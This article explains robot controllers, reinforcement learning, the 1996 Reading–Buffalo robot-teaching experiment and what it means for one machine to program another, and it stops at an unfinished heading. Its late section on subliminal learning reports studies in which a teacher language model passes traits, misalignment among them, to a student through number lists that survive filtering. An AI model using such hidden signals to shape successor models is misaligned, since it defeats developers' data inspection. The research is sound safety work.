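# Robots that program other robots, and machines that copy or improve themselves

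## How robots are controlled and how they learn

A robot is a machine with sensors and motors that acts in the physical world. The word "machine" is broader and includes software, which may not move anything. For most of the history of robotics, people wrote the instructions that decided what a robot did and rewrote them when the job changed. Researchers have since built robots that pass on what they have learned to other robots, AI systems that write programs for robots, and software that copies itself from one computer to another. In November 1996, a small robot at the University of Reading in England sent what it had learned about avoiding obstacles to a second robot in Buffalo, New York. Kevin Warwick, who led the Reading group, took this as a warning about machines that no longer need people to program them. Whether he was right depends partly on where a robot's behaviour comes from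 and what it takes to change it.

### A controller for a small wheeled robot

The controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into motor commands. It is usually a program on a small onboard computer, but it can be just a few wires. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose light sensors were wired directly to their wheel motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster, the vehicle swerves away from a lamp. If the wires are crossed so that each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the vehicle steers into the lamp.

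Take a robot with two wheels, a motor for each, and a sensor at the front that measures the distance to whatever lies ahead. It has no steering. When both wheels turn at the same speed the robot goes straight, and when the right wheel turns more slowly than the left the robot bends to the right. The crudest controller for it has a single rule: drive forward until something is near, then stop. A slightly better one steers away from the obstacle:

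left wheel speed = 10

right wheel speed = 10 − *k* × (50 − distance), whenever the distance is below 50

Speeds are in centimetres per second and distances in centimetres. With *k* at 0.4, a wall 60 centimetres away has no effect, and both wheels run at 10. At 30 centimetres the right wheel drops to 2 and the robot turns. At 10 centimetres the formula gives −6, so the right wheel runs backwards and the turn becomes much sharper. If *k* were 0.05, the right wheel would still run at 8 at that distance, and the robot would turn too gently to avoid the wall. If *k* were 3, it would swerve away from objects nearly half a metre away.

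The numbers 10, 50 and *k* are the controller's parameters. Ben-Ari and Mondada's robotics textbook explains that a control algorithm computes motor commands from the error, which is the gap between the robot's present state and its target state. How well the algorithm performs depends on parameters called gains, which an engineer can find by experiment. Here *k* is a gain, and the error is 50 minus the distance.

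This robot's behavior changes if someone rewrites the formula or if the numbers in it change. With a fixed program, a person chooses both the formula and the numbers, and the robot follows the same rule on every run. With a learning controller, a person writes the formula and a procedure for adjusting the numbers, and the procedure then sets them based on the robot's experience. A message containing only numbers can therefore change how a robot behaves without changing its program.

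Hand-written controllers can be far more elaborate than this one. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, work through the case of a robot arm with two links of equal length *l* that moves in a flat plane. If the joints stand at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand is at

x = *l* cos θ₁ + *l* cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = *l* sin θ₁ + *l* sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

The controller has to solve the reverse problem of finding joint angles that put the hand at a given place. For an arm with two links, it can calculate the angles directly with algebra. For most real arms, it has to search by trying candidate angles and reducing the hand's remaining distance from the target. Every obstacle in the workspace rules out some angles. A feedback term, again with a gain, then corrects the difference between where the hand should be and the position the sensors measure.

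This works well in a factory, where little moves unexpectedly, but it is harder elsewhere. Capuano and colleagues point out that tuning gains is laborious and specific to one system, that friction, contact and soft objects are hard to model accurately, and that a new task or robot often means respecifying goals and constraints at several stages of the software. They favor learning, and their tutorial accompanies a library of robot-learning software from the company Hugging Face, but they also consider six decades of classical robotics too valuable to throw away. The difficulties they list are the usual reasons engineers turn to learning.

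### Learning by reward and punishment

Reinforcement learning is one way to set a controller's parameters without working them out by hand. In their May 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say it is appealing because a person can program a machine by reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task. At each step the learner receives some indication of the state of its surroundings, selects an action, and receives a number, the reward, which may be negative. The aim is to find a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that maximizes the total reward over the long run. A common way to calculate that total is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

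Nobody tells the learner which action would have been best. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer. The same action in the same state can also have different results. In an example from the survey, a learner in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. Its next action brings a reward of −4 and returns it to state 65, where action 2 now brings a reward of 5 and leads to state 44. The learner therefore can't judge an action well from a single try, and if it always repeats the action with the highest reward so far, it may never find a better one. Most methods need a way to balance trying other actions against repeating those that have worked.

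The wheeled robot can learn in this way with very little machinery. Suppose that its sensor distinguishes only "near" (close enough to hit within a second) and "clear", and that it can either drive forward or turn right. That makes four combinations of situation and action. The controller stores one number for each, all zero at the start, and usually takes the action with the higher number, with an occasional try of the other. A second of movement without a bump earns 1 point, and a bump costs 10. After every action the controller shifts the stored number a tenth of the way towards the reward that came back. One bump takes the entry for "near, drive forward" from 0 to −1, and a second bump takes it to −1.9. The entry for "near, turn right" meanwhile creeps up from 0 to 0.1 and beyond. Before long the robot turns away from walls, although nobody wrote a rule that tells it to. The four stored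 numbers are parameters, and they hold everything the robot has learned. (Fuller methods also credit an action with the discounted value of the situation it leads to, so that the learner can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.)

But a person still chose the reward, and in this example chose it badly, because a robot that spins on the spot never bumps into anything and collects its point every second. Giving the robot 2 points for moving forward would fix that.

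Real robots had learned by reward before the Reading experiment. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that learned to juggle a devil stick, a tapered rod batted back and forth between two hand-held sticks. After about 40 attempts, it could keep going for hundreds of hits. Another robot learned to push large boxes about as well as a human-written program could. In a third project, four mobile robots learned to gather small disks and carry them to a destination. Each learned on its own, without explicit communication with the others, and had less than 20 minutes of battery life in which to learn. They ended up performing almost as well as a simple hand-made controller.

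Kaelbling and colleagues found in their survey that the builders of all these systems had to add their own knowledge to make the learning work. For the disk collectors, people split the job into subtasks and reduced the sensor readings to a few yes-or-no features. The researchers judged that without such help the robots would not have learned anything worthwhile within their working lives. Programmers were still needed, but their effort had moved from writing the rules to choosing the reward, the categories and the list of possible actions.

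### Neural networks, language models and agents

A table of four numbers is enough for a toy robot, but backgammon has roughly 10<sup>20</sup> positions, too many for any computer to store a separate number for each. The usual solution is a neural network, a large formula that combines many small units of the same kind. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer of units. The weights are the network's main parameters. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Since similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, a trained network can often produce a usable answer for a case that was not in its training examples.

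Kaelbling and colleagues give the best-known example of their time, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built. Its network took in a board position and estimated the probability that the player to move would win, and it trained by playing against itself. After 300,000 training games, one version lost to top human professionals by 13 points over 51 games. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games, lost by one point over 40 games. Here too the program used some human knowledge, in the form of board features that Tesauro chose by hand. A version given little more than the raw position played respectably but below professional standard.

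A network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers called weights. Anyone with that list and a computer that can run the same network can reproduce the skill without repeating the training.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Today's models often have many billions of weights. A model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Its training material includes a great deal of computer code, so it can write programs as well as prose. Developers usually train it further, partly by reward, to follow instructions, and then keep its weights fixed while people use it.

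In the older sense of the word, used by Kaelbling and colleagues, an "agent" is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, so the wheeled robot is one. The word now mostly means a language model that runs inside a loop of ordinary software. The model writes out an action, such as a command to run or a file to open. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next action. What such an agent can affect depends on the software around it and the permissions people give it. For example, an agent that can write to a robot's files can change the robot's controller. Capuano and colleagues describe networks that control robots of several types from written instructions.

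### Robots on the web before 1996

Robots had been connected to the internet before 1996. *The Mercury Project* (Goldberg and Wiegley, 2000) describes how a team at the University of Southern California guessed in the spring of 1994 that the World Wide Web, then only a couple of years old, could give the public access to a teleoperated robot, one that a person controls from a distance. The team had one online by the end of that summer. Goldberg's announcement of the site described a commercial robot arm over a bed of sand, with a camera on the arm that sent users live images and a pneumatic system that let them direct short bursts of compressed air. The site stayed online for about seven months.

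The University of Western Australia followed within weeks with a telerobot that Kenneth Taylor developed for his doctorate. It was a six-axis industrial arm. Visitors to its web page received still pictures of the workspace and could use the arm to pick up and move wooden blocks. In October of the same year, Cox and Baruch (1994) presented the web in *Robotic Telescopes* as a kind of museum, with a robotic telescope from the University of Bradford as an interactive exhibit. Goldberg's next project, the TeleGarden, let web users tend a small garden of living plants through a robot arm. By mid-April 1996 it had over 7,500 registered members and was receiving an average of 5,000 requests a day to move the arm, according to Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of digital art.

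Every command to these arms came from a person. The controller at the far end converted each requested position into joint movements, but the request moved the arm only once and left the controller unchanged. The message from Reading to Buffalo, by contrast, came from a robot's learning and changed how the receiving robot would respond afterwards.

### Three questions

Discussions of robots that program each other often confuse three questions: whether a machine can change another machine, whether it can copy itself (as a physical object or as software), and whether it can improve itself. The Reading experiment is relevant to the first, though how much it showed depends on what "program" means. Answering one question does not answer the others, because changing a machine requires only access to its program or parameters, copying one requires the materials or computer space for a second, and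 improving one requires a way to find changes that make it do better on some measure.

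## The 1996 experiment between Reading and Buffalo

The experiment took place on a Friday in November 1996 and used two robots that Warwick's group had made and programmed. Bashful stayed at the University of Reading, and Happy was at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York. Buffalo's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering provided the computing platform. Nobody steered the robots after they were switched on.

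### The day of the demonstration

According to Goldbaum's *Robot Teachers*, a report for Buffalo's university newspaper, the aim was for one robot to teach the other to move gracefully around a small enclosure. Each robot started with two rules, that it is good to go forward and that it is good to move away from objects. Iain Goodhew, a Reading doctoral student who was in Buffalo for the day, called these rules instincts.

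While Happy was the student, it stood still and collected the information Bashful was sending. A few moments later it began to move erratically, and soon it was gliding across the floor and avoiding the cardboard wall around it. The robots then swapped roles, so that each was teacher once and student once. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from its partner. This probably helped with the swap, because a robot has to start without the skill to be a convincing student.

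At one point Happy started bumping into the wall. Goldbaum attributes this to a slippery floor or dust on the wheels, and reports that the robot slowed down moments later. Mohammed Safiuddin, a Buffalo professor who specialized in industrial automation, compared the robot to a baby that stops bumping into things after a couple of tries. He hoped the work would lead to machines that could correct their own faults by following instructions sent over the internet.

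Reuters covered the event from Reading. The story survives in Blanco-Losada's message *Re: the robot scenario* (1996), which copied it to an internet discussion list the next morning. In the story, Warwick calls the experiment "a major breakthrough for machinekind" and the first time one robot had programmed another. David Keating, who had started the research programme six years earlier and thought of the internet link, had the more modest aim of showing that computers can learn as people do, by communicating what they have learned. Reuters describes the lesson from Britain to America but not the one in the other direction.

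The sources differ on the date. Blanco-Losada sent his message on Saturday, 16 November, and wrote that the story had appeared the day before. Reuters and Goldbaum both place the event on a Friday, so the date would be 15 November. However, University at Buffalo's *Classroom Spans The Globe As Robots Learn A Lesson Via The Internet* (1996), a press release in the university's online archive, is dated Thursday, 19 September. It opens with the same exclamation as Goldbaum's newspaper report and lists her as the contact, so it almost certainly concerns the same project. The archive's date may be wrong, or the university may have publicized a plan or an earlier trial. November is the safer date because it rests on a time-stamped message that quotes a news story about a very recent event.

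### The Seven Dwarfs

Happy and Bashful belonged to a group of small robots that their makers called the Seven Dwarfs. On his home page, *Dr. Ian Kelly*, Kelly writes that he designed the communicating version with Keating and others and built the robots himself. Each robot had three wheels, measured about 15 centimetres across and weighed about 600 grams. According to the Reuters story, the robots could also find a recharger and dock with it when their batteries ran low. A later version went on sale in 2001 as Cybot, a kit that readers of the magazine *Real Robots* assembled at home.

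The robots' processor was an 8 MHz Z80, a type of eight-bit chip sold since the 1970s. It was slow even for 1996, but the learning method needed very little calculation.

The robots sensed objects with ultrasound. A transducer sends out a pulse too high for people to hear, and the robot times the echo. Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, so the echo from an object half a metre away returns after roughly three thousandths. *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1996) describes three sets of transducers, facing forward, front-left and front-right. Goldbaum's newspaper report gives four sensors for the robots in the demonstration. Either those robots had an extra one or the count is wrong, but the learning method works with three.

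The group's earlier robots had worked alone. In *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995) stress that those robots had no cable to an outside power supply or computer and that nobody controlled them by radio. Kelly and Keating then added a communication link. Each robot still chose its own movements, and the link carried no driving commands.

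### How one robot learned

If each of the three sensors reports distance as a number from 0 to 255, which is what an eight-bit chip handles most easily, there are 256 × 256 × 256 possible readings, or about 16.8 million. No small robot could try out actions in each of them. Kelly and Keating reduced them to five situations:

- no object near the robot;
- an obstacle in the distance to the left;
- an obstacle in the distance to the right;
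- an obstacle near the left;
- an obstacle near the right.

The program has no separate situation for an obstacle straight ahead, so it has to treat the obstacle as being on the left or the right.

Each of the two motors could run forwards, run backwards or stop, which makes nine possible actions.

| | Right motor forwards | Right motor stopped | Right motor backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left motor forwards** | drives straight ahead | turns right | spins right on the spot |
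| **Left motor stopped** | turns left | stands still | backs up, front swinging right |
| **Left motor backwards** | spins left on the spot | backs up, front swinging left | reverses straight |

For every situation, the robot stored nine probabilities, one for each action. Kelly and Keating call each set of nine a fuzzy automaton. An automaton here is a small decision-making device that changes with feedback, and engineers use "fuzzy" for categories without sharp boundaries, such as near and far. Learning changed the 45 probabilities in the robot's five automata.

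The robot chose one of nine actions by a random draw weighted by their probabilities. It carried out the action for a short time and then judged the result by the two rules Goodhew described. Going forward counted as success if no object was in range, and getting further away counted as success if an object was fairly near. Success raised the probability of that action in that situation, and failure lowered it.

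A worked example shows how quickly this can go. The size of the steps here is illustrative, and so is the exact formula. Suppose that all nine actions start with the same probability, 1/9 or 0.111, and that after a success the chosen action moves a fifth of the way towards certainty:

new probability = *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

Every other action keeps four fifths of its probability, so the nine probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose Happy has a wall near its left side and happens to draw "spin right". The distance to the wall grows, so the action succeeds. Its probability rises from 0.111 to 0.289, and each of the other eight falls to 0.089. On the roulette wheel, the slice for "spin right" grows from 40 degrees to 104.

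After a failure, the chosen action could lose a fifth of its probability, with the loss spread evenly over the other actions. An action at 0.111 would drop to 0.089, and each of the other eight would rise only to 0.114. The robot therefore learns much less from one failure than from one success, because a failure rules out only one of nine actions, while a success points to one that works.

Kelly studied this difference in his doctoral thesis, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*. He reports that reward and punishment together clearly worked better than either alone, and that reward alone worked much better than punishment alone. The arithmetic above suggests why reward matters more. Punishment still helps because a poor action sometimes succeeds by luck, and without punishment nothing would directly lower its probability again.

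Kelly and Keating say that their two rules are general and give the robot no information about which actions to take. This is fair for the four situations with an obstacle, where the rule rewards distance from the obstacle and the robot has to find out which motor commands produce it. With a motor wired backwards, the same procedure would have found different commands that worked. The claim is weaker for the situation with nothing in range, because "it is good to go forward" comes close to naming the action that runs both motors forwards.

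The designers had also made the problem small before the robot began. Choosing one of nine actions for each of five situations gives 9<sup>5</sup>, or 59,049, possible policies, and many of those would keep a robot off the walls fairly well. People supplied the categories, actions and reward, and the machine filled in the numbers, as in the projects that Kaelbling and colleagues surveyed.

### What one robot sent to the other

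In shared experience learning, as Kelly defines it, each robot transmits the situation it is in, the action it tried and the reward it received. The receiver updates its own probabilities as if it had tried the action itself.

In the example, Happy has succeeded once with "spin right" beside a left-hand wall, and its probability for that action is 0.289. Across the Atlantic, Bashful meets a wall on its own left, spins right, gets clear and sends the three items. Happy applies the same formula as before, and its probability for the action rises to 0.431, although Happy has not moved.

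Such a message is tiny. Five situations, nine actions and two outcomes make 90 combinations, which fit into seven bits, less than a single typed character takes up in a computer's memory. (A graded reward would need a little more.) The message also doesn't have to arrive quickly. A steering command that comes a second late may send a robot into a wall, but a report that spinning right worked beside a left-hand wall is just as useful a second later. Losing a message does little damage too. If one in twenty goes missing, the only effect is that the receiver learns from nineteen experiences instead of twenty. The method therefore suited the internet of 1996.

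Sharing results this way requires the two robots to be alike. If one robot's left and right motors were swapped, every report it received about turning would be wrong for it. The same builders made Happy and Bashful to the same design, so each could use the other's results as its own.

The robots may not have used exactly this method on the day of the demonstration. Bashful may instead have finished learning and then sent its 45 probabilities for Happy to copy. The reports from the day fit better with the robots sharing experiences. A robot that had copied a finished table should have driven well from its first movement, unless its floor or wheels were very different from Bashful's. Happy moved erratically at first, and according to the Reuters story it was then able to learn by trial and error on its own microprocessors. With the illustrative numbers, a robot that has received two successes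 for an action chooses something else 57% of the time, which would look erratic.

The erratic start may have another cause. A robot that already avoids walls seldom gets close to one, so its reports mostly describe open floor. A student robot trained only on those reports would learn what to do in the middle of the pen but very little about what to do at the edge.

Accounts also differ on what kind of controller the robots had. Some later ones say the Reading robot had an artificial neural network. Kelly, Keating and Warwick's papers on shared learning from 1996 to 1998 consistently describe fuzzy automata, and the two rules in the 1996 paper are the ones Goodhew explained to the newspaper in Buffalo. The group could have loaded different software for the occasion, but the builders' papers are the better evidence. The type of controller affects how easily a person can check what a robot has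 learned. Someone can read a table of 45 probabilities line by line and see which action the robot favours beside a left-hand wall, which is seldom possible with the weights of a neural network.

The sources describe the link differently. Kelly and Keating write of a radio communication system, and Goldbaum reports that each robot sent radio-frequency signals to a personal computer in the same laboratory, which passed them on over the internet. Kelly's thesis describes the system used in the shared-learning experiments as infrared, with standard radio-frequency technology. These could be two systems from different years, or a single system, because infrared light can carry a signal that ordinary FM radio parts encode and decode, and someone describing the electronics might call it radio. The infrared system used different frequencies for different transmissions so that messages from several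 robots did not collide. The learning method would have worked the same way over either link.

### Learning alone and learning together

The Reading group made several controlled comparisons to test whether the messages help. In the 1996 study by Kelly and Keating, two robots learned at the same time, and one passed its experiences to the other. The sender learned only from its own trials, while the receiver learned from both robots' trials. Learning with shared experience was faster and more robust. Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997), in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots*, used the same one-way arrangement and got the same result.

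This design is sensible because the two robots run the same program at the same time and differ in whether they receive messages. It doesn't rule out that one robot was better built. Repeating the runs with the roles swapped would settle that.

The group then had robots share experiences in both directions. *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1998) reports that two robots that shared with each other learned faster and more repeatably than robots learning individually. *Increased learning rates through the sharing of experiences* (Kelly and Keating, 1998) reports that, with two and four robots, speed and repeatability both improved as more robots took part. A conference paper, *Increasing Mobile Robot Learning Rates Through Sharing of Experiences* (Keating and Kelly, 1998), also reports that groups of two or four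 learned faster and more robustly than without sharing.

The paper describes these gains without giving times in minutes, but they can be roughly estimated. Under the illustrative formula, an action needs ten successes in a row to rise from 0.111 to above 0.9. A robot with one equally successful partner needs five of its own, and a robot with three such partners needs two or three. At a fixed step size, four robots could at best cut the learning time to about a quarter. They would save less time whenever they met different situations or lost messages.

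The improvement in repeatability has a similar explanation. Suppose only one of the nine actions works in some situation and the robot is still choosing at random. The chance that ten tries all miss the right action is (8/9)<sup>10</sup>, or about 31%, so a lone robot would often be unlucky, and some runs would go much worse than others. Two robots that share their results make twenty tries between them, which cuts the chance of missing to about 9%. With four robots and forty tries, it is under 1%.

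Kelly and Keating also report that sharing lets the robots use higher learning rates. A learning rate is the size of the step after each result, 0.2 in the example. Large steps are risky for a robot on its own because its evidence is noisy. A stray echo can make a bad action look like a success, and with a step of 0.5 that one mistake would raise the action's probability from 0.111 to 0.556. The robot would then make the wrong move more than half the time until failures corrected it. If a partner then reports a real success with a different action, the same formula cuts the bad action's probability to 0.278. This is probably part of why sharing makes larger steps workable, and larger steps would let a group beat the limit of a quarter.

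These studies support the claim that sharing experience speeds up learning on this task, but they are not five independent confirmations, because the same few people wrote all the papers and used the same kind of robot and the same problem. Obstacle avoidance also suits sharing unusually well, because every robot meets the same five situations and an action that works for one robot works for the others.

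### What a demonstration without a control can show

At the public demonstration in November 1996, the audience saw one robot, Happy, go from standing still to erratic movement to smooth driving. But Happy was running its own learning program. If the internet link had failed without anyone noticing, Happy would still have started with random movements, bumped into things and improved. An observer could not have told from the sequence alone how much of the skill came from Reading.

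The team could easily have run a control by starting Happy from scratch several times with Bashful's messages and several times without, and timing how long it took before it could drive for a minute without touching the wall. Switching off Happy's own learning after it had listened would have been an even more direct test, because any skill it then showed must have come over the link. Sending scrambled messages would have shown whether the content mattered.

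The incident with the slippery floor or dusty wheels illustrates the same problem. Goldbaum reports the robot's slowing down as evidence that it could adapt, and it may be. But the nine actions in Kelly and Keating's paper don't include driving slowly. A robot limited to those actions could seem slower only because it chose "stop" more often, its wheels slipped or its battery weakened, and one incident isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

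The demonstration did show that one robot's messages could reach another on a different continent through ordinary computers and the public internet, and the receiving robot ended up driving well. Safiuddin said at the time that robots in different countries needed no extraordinary hardware or software to communicate. The evidence that such messages improve learning comes from the laboratory studies. That finding should also hold over the internet as long as most of the messages arrive, because distance doesn't change what a report about a wall means.

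The 1999 edition of the *Guinness Book of Records* credited Warwick with the first robot learning experiment over the internet. That claim is narrower than the one he made to reporters, and easier to defend. Kelly and Keating published their study of one robot passing experience to another in the same year as the demonstration, and their experiments very probably took place before it. If such a transfer counts as programming, the first robot to program another probably did so inside the Reading laboratory, without the internet.

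## What it means for one machine to program another

Whether Bashful programmed Happy depends on what the word requires. Machines send each other signals all the time without programming anything. A thermostat switches a boiler on, and the boiler responds to the next signal exactly as it responded to the last. Three questions separate that case from the ones that worried Warwick:

1. Who produced the content that the sender passes on?
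2. Does the receiver's behaviour stay changed once the exchange is over?
3. Can the receiver refuse the content?

A machine counts as the producer of the content if the content depends on information that the machine obtained and people did not supply. This is the case if the content could have differed even with the same human input. A change lasts if it affects how the receiver responds to later situations. A receiver can reject content if its program tests what arrives and discards whatever fails, though a person has usually written that test.

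By this definition, one machine programs another when content it produced itself makes a lasting change in the other. This is true whether or not the receiver can refuse the content, but the ability to refuse matters for safety, because a receiver that doesn't test content will accept faulty or hostile content as readily as good content.

### Experiences, parameters, code and goals

One machine can make a lasting change in another by sending it an experience, a set of parameters, code, or a goal. These are listed roughly in order of how much each determines the receiver's later behaviour.

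Shared experience constrains the receiver least, because the receiver's own learning rule determines what it learns from that experience. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) simulated hunters that learned to chase prey across a grid. When one hunter made a catch, it sent the other its whole record of what it had sensed, what it had done and the rewards it had received, and the other replayed the record to update its own policy. Two novices learned much faster from the records of an expert that always took the shortest path. Hunters could use each other's records even when they could see different distances. Sharing sped up learning but did not change the hunters' eventual level of skill.

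Parameters determine more of the receiving machine's behavior, because they go straight into its controller. Tan's hunters could also average their policies at regular intervals, but this works only between agents of the same kind. Tan points out that a hunter could adopt the other's decision only where it lacked confidence in its own, which is a simple form of refusal.

Code can replace the formula, the categories, the learning rule and even the test that would have refused it.

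A goal leaves the receiver's present movements alone but determines what all its later learning works towards. Suppose a message to Happy reversed one rule, so that getting closer to a wall counted as success. Its 45 probabilities would still be good ones at first. With the illustrative step size of a fifth, ten failures in a row would then take "spin right" beside a left-hand wall from 0.9 to below 0.1. Restoring the old probabilities would help only for a while, because the robot would unlearn them again. The reversal needs a single bit, while the full table of probabilities takes 45 bytes at one byte each, so the size of a message is a poor guide to its effect. (The order isn't strict either, since code can contain a goal.)

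Matarić (1997) had robots send each other rewards, but not the rule that generated them, which people had written. Four robots collected pucks, and each had to learn to give way to the others. Giving way delays a robot, so it would learn not to if it received only its own reward. The robot that went ahead therefore shared its reward with the one that yielded. In over 90% of trials, all four learned to yield and to tell each other where the pucks were, after 20 to 25 minutes on average.

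### Five hard cases

The table applies the three questions to five cases where the word "program" is doubtful, and to the Reading robots.

| Case | Who produced the content? | Does the change last? | Can the receiver refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory computer loading a machine tool | A person, or software working from a person's design | Only if the tool stores the program | Only content it cannot read |
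| Compiler | A person, whose text the compiler translates | Yes | No |
| Software update released by a person | People | Yes | Yes, if it checks who sent the update |
| Robot imitating another robot | The robot it watches, by acting | Yes | Yes, if its program selects what to copy |
| Computer virus | A person, though the program makes the copies | Yes | Seldom |
| Bashful and Happy | Bashful, within categories people chose | Until switch-off | No test in the published method |

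A factory computer often sends a machine tool its cutting instructions one block at a time, because the tool's memory is too small for the whole program. The tool carries out each block without storing it. If the tool has enough memory, it stores the whole program, and the change to the tool lasts. Design software frequently writes the instructions, but the same drawing and settings produce the same output. The software uses no information it gathered itself, so the person who drew the part is still the program's producer.

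The same reasoning applies to a compiler, which turns the text that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. The output would be hard to write by hand, but the compiler adds nothing to what the programmer asked for. Similarly, a server that sends a software update to a million devices only passes on what it was given.

Imitation is harder to classify because there may be no message between the machines. *A Robot Controller Using Learning by Imitation* (Hayes and Demiris, 1994) describes a controller, built both in simulation and on a robot, that lets one agent learn by perceiving and copying another. The behaviour comes from the robot being copied, and the change in the learner can last. But the copied robot needs no link to the learner, and the learner's own program alone turns what it perceives into a rule. It makes more sense to say that the learner changed itself, using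 the other robot as an example.

Cohen (1987) defines a computer virus as a program that infects others by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. It spreads using the authorizations of each user who runs an infected program, so the computer treats its changes as permitted. A virus makes a lasting change without having learned anything, and a person wrote the original. The words "possibly evolved" allow for a virus whose changes depend on what it encounters, and such a virus would come closer to being a producer. Programs that copy themselves across networks are dangerous regardless of who or what wrote them.

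### Whether 1996 was the first time

In the Reuters story that Blanco-Losada copied, Warwick said, "This is the first time a robot has ever programd another robot." (The spelling is Reuters'.) If programming only means loading lasting instructions into another machine, factory computers were doing it well before 1996. If the sender must also have produced the content, factory computers don't qualify but Bashful still does, because its messages depended on what it had bumped into.

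Even then, there are earlier candidates. Tan's hunters had exchanged learned policies three years earlier, but only in simulation. Hayes and Demiris's robot learned from another agent without receiving a program from it. The closest candidate is still Kelly and Keating's own laboratory work at Reading. Goldbaum, writing for Buffalo, claimed only that robots on different continents had communicated over the internet for the first time, which is much more defensible.

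The word "programmed" is also too strong, and "taught" describes the experiment better. People had written the learning rule, the situations and the reward. If Bashful sent experiences, it had 90 possible messages, and none of them could have given Happy a tenth action or a new goal. A faulty Bashful could at most have taught Happy to hit walls. The experiment still counts as one robot programming another under the definition above, but it is a weak case.

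### Training one model on another's outputs

AI developers now routinely do something similar with neural networks. In knowledge distillation, they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the method to Hinton and colleagues, who introduced it for image classification in 2015.

An ordinary training example pairs a picture with one right answer. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible answer. Its network first produces a score *z* for each one, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

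*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

*T* is a number called the temperature. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph 5 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 0 for "truck". At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%. At *T* = 4 they are about 57%, 27% and 16%, which makes it easier to see that this cat looks more like a fox than a truck, information that the label "cat" leaves out. Training adjusts the student's weights to make −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub> smaller, which moves the student's probabilities *q* towards the teacher's probabilities *p*.

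Developers often train a smaller language model, the student, on text from a stronger one, the teacher, instead of on the teacher's probabilities. They collect the teacher's step-by-step answers and train the student to predict them. The teacher produces the content, and the change lasts because it is in the student's weights. The student has no test of its own for rejecting answers, so that is left to the developers, who can filter the text before training.

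### Subliminal learning

Filtering depends on someone recognizing what should not get through. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In the basic experiment, the researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, such as to love owls, and then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same model, never sees the instruction, and trains only on these numbers. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

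*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that the original experiments also used computer code and written reasoning as the training data, and misalignment as well as animal preferences as the trait. The paper's replication used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, and 10,000 number lists for each of ten animals. It confirmed the general finding, though training made "elephant", "dog" and "tiger" less likely answers than in the control.

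The largest effect came from a new category, politicians. The control version of Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher model that favored Trump named him in about 78%. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally more weakly than numbers did. A second model, Gemma, showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and a third, Ministral, showed almost none. The team could not repeat the original study's main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers that fine-tuning service.

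Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to train a model further while adjusting far fewer numbers than full training does. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A setting called the rank determines how many numbers are trained. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a correction of rank 1 adjusts only 8,000. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all under full training. They also found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and concluded that the effect is fragile.

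*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. It argues that low ranks need larger learning rates. When the team tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also passed on the trait when the team used far more data. This comparison is better controlled, and it suggests that the effect depends on training choices but is not limited to LoRA.

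Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model's number lists pass on a trait to a student model only if both share a starting model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models, so this now looks like a strong tendency rather than a strict rule. Nobody has settled why. One explanation is that raising the probability of "owl" inside a network also raises the probabilities of certain unrelated words and numbers, and those numbers then appear more often in the teacher's lists. A student with the same internal links would pick up the preference by learning to produce those numbers. Another explanation is that the trait passes through rare places in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears if training skips those places.

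### Inspecting what one machine sends another

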